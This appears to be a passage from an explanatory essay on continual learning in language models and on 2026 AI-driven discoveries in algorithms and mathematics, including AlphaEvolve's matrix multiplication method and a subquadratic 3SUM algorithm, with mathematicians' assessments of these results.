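If understanding has to be in the weights, developers could try to train the textbook's content into them. One method is context distillation, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists among several ways to preserve what a model learns from a prompt. The model first answers questions with the text in its prompt, and developers then train it to give the same answers without the text. Each text requires a separate round of training.

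Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, is much faster. LoRA is a cheap way to adjust a model. It leaves each large table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows contain only 65,536 together. Developers normally find B and A by training, but Doc-to-LoRA uses a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs weights for the first. The hypernetwork reads a document and immediately produces an adjustment similar to what thousands of training steps might have given.

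Byrnes likes the idea but doesn't count it as real continual learning. One reason to agree is that the hypernetwork has fixed weights too. If its training covered only documents about familiar concepts, it may have as much trouble with a textbook on a new field as the language model does. Context distillation has a similar weakness, because if the model misinterprets the text in its prompt, distillation will train the same error into its weights.

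Going through the book in stages could help with this. A model could absorb the chapter on matrices into its weights before reading the chapter on eigenvectors. The first chapter would then be available in the model's early layers, so the number of layers would no longer limit how many concepts can build on one another. However, new training can damage old skills. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, large pretrained models suffer less from this than small ones, but current methods probably don't fully solve the problem of carrying knowledge forward.

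Other designs let part of the network change continuously while it reads. In Titans, a Google design from the end of 2024, a small memory network updates its weights whenever the input is surprising. A later design, Hope, has several blocks that update at different speeds, so some hold recent information while others change slowly. In one experiment, models had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written material, one after the other from text in the context. An ordinary transformer largely lost its ability to translate the first language after it was given the second. A model with three levels of changing weights did almost as well as when it had only one language to learn.

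Translation is an easier test than linear algebra, because a new language mostly has new words for familiar things. Byrnes expects that someone will eventually build a system with real continual learning and that its weights will change as it learns, so these designs don't contradict him. They would let researchers compare the two approaches directly by giving two copies of a model the same textbook on a field missing from their training data. One copy would keep the book in its prompt and could write as many notes as it liked, while the other would update its weights chapter by chapter. If only the second could go beyond the book, that would be strong evidence for Byrnes.

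## Algorithms that nobody knew before

In nearly all the tests so far, somebody already knew the answer, so a critic could suspect that the training data contained it. That suspicion is much harder to defend for an algorithm that experts had searched for without success for decades, especially if most had come to believe it didn't exist.

### Searching with a language model

The first well-known discoveries came from systems that combine a language model with a program that scores its suggestions. Romera-Paredes and others at Google DeepMind presented one such system, FunSearch, in *Nature* in December 2023. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which concerns lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. The goal is to find the largest set of lists in which no three add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the largest possible set has four lists, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11.

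FunSearch had the model write a short Python function that gives every possible list a priority, rather than write the lists themselves. A fixed program then went through the lists in order of priority and kept each one that broke no rule. With one of these functions, the program kept 512 lists for n = 8, compared with 496 in the best earlier construction.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and others at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can rewrite much longer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes roughly these steps:

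1. A person supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any attempt.
2. The system picks programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model reads the prompt and writes changes to the code.
4. A computer runs the changed programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the process returns to step 2.

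The database also keeps programs that differ in length or complexity, so it doesn't fill up with near copies of one good idea. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

The language model's weights stay the same throughout. All the progress accumulates in the database and reaches the model only through the prompt. AlphaEvolve's discoveries therefore happen at inference time, but the model is only one part of the system that makes them, and people contribute a lot too. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions.

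### One multiplication fewer

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The standard method needs 64, because each of the 16 entries in the answer takes four. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating each 4 × 4 matrix as four 2 × 2 blocks, and using his method both on the blocks and within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49.

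Nobody had improved on 49 for complex numbers in a way that also works on blocks. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had got down to 47 in 2022, but only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also takes 48, but it relies on a × b being equal to b × a. This is true of numbers and false of tables, so you can't apply Winograd's method to blocks within a larger table. AlphaEvolve's method has no such restriction. Applied over and over to blocks within blocks, it multiplies n × n tables in about n^2.792 steps, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's. (Methods with much lower exponents already existed, but they are useless at practical sizes.)

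A search program rewritten by AlphaEvolve found the 48 products; the language model did not write them down itself. The original program was a standard numerical search, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them by gradient descent until they describe a valid way to multiply. AlphaEvolve produced new versions of this program, and the evaluator scored each version by how few multiplications its methods needed.

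The model improved a search, which then found the algorithm. Its changes to the code were mostly familiar numerical optimisation tricks, such as adding noise or pushing values towards whole numbers. This is consistent with the view that models only recombine what they have read, but it shows that recombining known tricks, with a reliable score to select the useful combinations, can produce an algorithm that people had missed for 56 years.

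### Two hypotheses that turned out to be false

The strongest example is from October 2026. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents faster algorithms for two textbook problems, based on a discovery by an internal Anthropic model.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to 0. For example, among −7, −3, 1, 2, 5 and 9, the numbers −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method first sorts the numbers. Then, for each number, it looks for two others that complete the sum by starting at both ends of the sorted list and moving inwards. This takes about n steps per number, so about n² in all.

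All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook method considers each point in turn and checks, for every pair, whether a detour through that point is shorter than the best route so far. With n points, this takes about n³ steps.

Decades of work had produced only small improvements, none of which lowered the exponents 2 and 3. Many researchers concluded that nobody could lower them, and they built a theory on this assumption. They took it as evidence that a problem was hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast one for 3SUM. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, by Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul, Vassilevska Williams and colleagues, calls the 3SUM hypothesis central to this field.

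Both hypotheses are false. The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths, when the inputs are whole numbers that aren't extremely large.

### How the new algorithm works

Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a third one, which can be described with two groups of N people each and a much smaller number D of clubs. Given each person's club memberships and a long list of pairs, with one person from each group, the task is to count the clubs each pair shares.

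Checking one pair club by club takes D steps. You can also treat the memberships as two tables of 0s and 1s and multiply them, which gives the answers for all N² pairs at once. Even the fastest way of doing this takes at least N² steps, because it produces N² answers, including the ones you don't want.

The theorem covers lists of up to N²/√D pairs. With 100 clubs, that is one possible pair in ten, so checking them one at a time takes about 10N² steps. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063, or roughly 0.75N² in this example if you ignore constant factors. (In this form, the theorem requires N to be at least D¹⁸, so each group would need 10³⁶ people.)

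It gets below N² by leaving out parts of a known method. Fast multiplication methods apply a small identity repeatedly to blocks within blocks. This creates a tree of calculations, with the actual multiplications at the tips of the branches. The identity in this case comes from a 1981 paper by Arnold Schönhage:

Σ (xᵢ + pᵢⱼ)(yⱼ + qᵢⱼ) − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = Σ pᵢⱼqᵢⱼ

Both sums run over i and j from 1 to 3, and each column of p and each row of q adds up to zero. The ten multiplications on the left together give the sum on the right, in which Schönhage lets only four of the products be nonzero. Each of the first nine multiplications also contains one product xᵢyⱼ, mixed with errors that the algorithm eliminates, so ten multiplications compute what would ordinarily take 13.

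Computing the sum on the right takes all ten multiplications, but computing a single xᵢyⱼ takes only one. So at many points in the tree, a given answer depends on just one of the ten branches. The new algorithm follows only the branches that some pair on the list needs. This might not have saved much, because a long list could need nearly every branch. Most of the analysis goes into proving that different pairs share enough multiplications to keep the total below N².

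### Who did what, and how much it saves

An Anthropic employee asked the model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. Their security depends on the difficulty of a related problem, finding a set of points in a network whose connecting links have weights that add up to zero. The model instead found a fast algorithm for that problem, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. It wrote 16 million tokens in the session without further human input.

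Anthropic gave the algorithm to the two researchers in September. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced the model's route from the third problem with published ones, and turned the algorithm into a data structure that answers one query at a time. They also worked out many consequences, including faster methods for comparing RNA structures and for packing a knapsack. The core algorithm in their paper is essentially the model's. An internal Anthropic model later proved the main results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

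For a billion numbers, n² is only about 1.017 times as large as n^1.9992, so the new algorithm would save less than 2% of the time even if each step took equally long in both methods. Halving the number of steps would require about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The textbook methods remain faster in practice because the new algorithm's constant factors are enormous, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams acknowledge. The discovery matters because researchers had built a whole theory on the assumption that no such algorithm existed.

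### A wave of results

In February 2026, most of AI's successes with open problems were much more modest. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reported that AI tools had helped with around 100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. At first the tools mainly found existing solutions to similar problems, and in at least two cases ChatGPT constructed an original proof.

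By October, OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The unreleased model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly one in eleven. It used an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation per result. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost every result came from a single agent and a single prompt. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes part of the prompt, which told the model to find a full solution even if the problem was open.

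Several of these results are algorithms. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, lists new methods for multiplying whole numbers and for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. Both take slightly fewer than n log n steps, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The exponent on the logarithm falls only from 1 to about 0.9999999999999, so these algorithms are even further from practical use than the one for 3SUM. For multiplying large tables of numbers, thezvi gives a new exponent of 2.25, down from about 2.37.

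Леви, in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, describes a Google system based on Gemini 4 that produced a new method for splitting large numbers into prime factors. Existing methods were either fast in practice but had no proof that they always work, or had a proof but were slower. The new method has a proof and is as fast as the unproven ones, though it doesn't break real encryption.

By early December, djbinder was calling the leading AI systems superhuman at solving open mathematical problems (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). Dozens of these problems had been solved within a few months, some by AI alone and others by people with heavy AI assistance.

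Leech and colleagues report that only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's release (21%) were counterexamples, single cases that break a general claim, and that most of the others were general proofs. This goes against the common suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples because a machine can test so many candidates. Testing huge numbers of cases can't explain most of these successes, since a general proof usually has to cover infinitely many.

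### What mathematicians make of the ideas

The 3SUM algorithm is a new combination of old ideas. It uses Strassen's recursion, Schönhage's identity, a method that Don Coppersmith built on that identity in 1982, and links between problems that researchers had worked out over many years. The new parts are skipping unneeded branches in this particular tree and proving that this saves enough work. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, two leading experts, mention in a footnote that they had tried similar approaches with better-known identities and failed. The model found the version they had missed, which uses an older identity with an unusually convenient pattern.

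Opinions of other results vary. In July 2026 Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim that certain functions built from polynomials can always be reversed. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing". He pointed out that there are a great many polynomials, and that checking them is hard for people but not for machines.

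A counterexample can still contain a valuable idea. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which proposed a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Noga Alon of Princeton called it arguably the best-known problem in its area, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Alberto (2026), in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, quotes mathematicians who praised the solution and saw it as evidence that AI can have original ideas.

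The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that within a week, human researchers had adapted the model's core technique and used it to disprove another major conjecture. This is better evidence than praise, because a lucky arrangement of points would not have given them a technique to reuse.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, made the strongest statement about a new concept. The conjecture implies that, for many problems, it is hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those known methods give. OpenAI's release included a proof, and Moshkovitz read it that evening. Her husband, Aaronson, published messages in which she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". (A code here is a way of writing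 information with enough redundancy to reveal errors.) She added that the code was neither of the two she would have expected, and described its recursive construction as alien.

This was a first impression. Moshkovitz also found much of the paper unclear, and Aaronson wrote at the time that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. A construction that looks unfamiliar at first may turn out to resemble known ones once people have studied it.

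The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released it in November, after extensive work with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* (2026), the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library have full confidence in the proof. SBS's *160년 난제 리만 가설마저 풀어낸 AI…인간 수학자는 번역가로 전락할까* (2026) reports that arithmetic and algebraic geometry make up 23% of the code, representation theory 18%, and analytic number theory, the field traditionally used to study the problem, only 0.5%. This suggests an unusual combination of fields, though the amount of code is a poor measure of how much each field contributed to the ideas. Леви reports that mathematicians have started a project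 on Terence Tao's blog to turn the code into a text that people can read.

Many mathematicians doubt that such results will help them understand anything. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) describes an open letter in which 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that AI companies could close off lines of research without producing new techniques. The letter was written before OpenAI's October release and is about how companies use open problems, so it doesn't settle whether the proofs contain new ideas.

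A model could also have copied from unpublished work. After OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, an academic suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished research. OpenAI denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The blog post *Slopocalypse* raises the same possibility for the October results. Outsiders generally can't rule out such copying because they can't inspect the training data. For 3SUM it is unlikely, because the people best placed to have written an unpublished solution had tried and failed.

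### What happened at inference time

The place of the learning differs from one discovery to the next:

| Discovery | How the system worked | Weights during the work |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev's sorting routines, new Shellsort distances | A network proposed steps or programs, and a computer scored them | Changing |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | A language model rewrote programs, and a computer scored them | Fixed |
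| 3SUM and shortest paths | One model wrote 16 million tokens in a session | Probably fixed |
| Most of OpenAI's October results | One agent worked from one prompt, for about three hours on average | Probably fixed |

For the last two rows, "probably" is an inference from how companies normally run such models. Alman and Vassilevska Williams measure the session by its output and don't mention the weights. A few hours of computation per problem would also leave little time to retrain a large model on each one. If the weights did stay fixed, the model in each case produced a correct algorithm or proof that its training data did not contain. Its training may still have included a lot of practice on similar research problems, so the weights probably already contained some general methods for approaching them.

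None of these algorithms arose in a single forward pass. Writing 16 million tokens takes 16 million passes, so a model can try an identity, calculate what it would save, and drop it for another. AlphaEvolve relies even more on trial and error, because its evaluator discards most of what the model proposes. Much of the success may come from finding out quickly what doesn't work, as with the agents that tested their programs in unfamiliar languages. It is unknown how well a model could invent algorithms without such checks, and the discoveries of 2026 don't test this.

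They do bear on Byrnes's doubt that a model can build on concepts that exist only in its context. If the code in the Unique Games proof is as new as Moshkovitz thinks, the model had to define it, prove things about it, and use those results in a much longer argument, all within the text it had written. Byrnes could reply that the code is a clever arrangement of concepts already in the weights. Nobody can say how far the code is from those concepts until people understand the proof.

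The models' working could help answer this, but OpenAI has published only condensed summaries of it, for ten of its results. A full record of the 3SUM session would be especially useful because it would show whether the model began with the same identities the two experts had tried without success, and what led it to Schönhage's.
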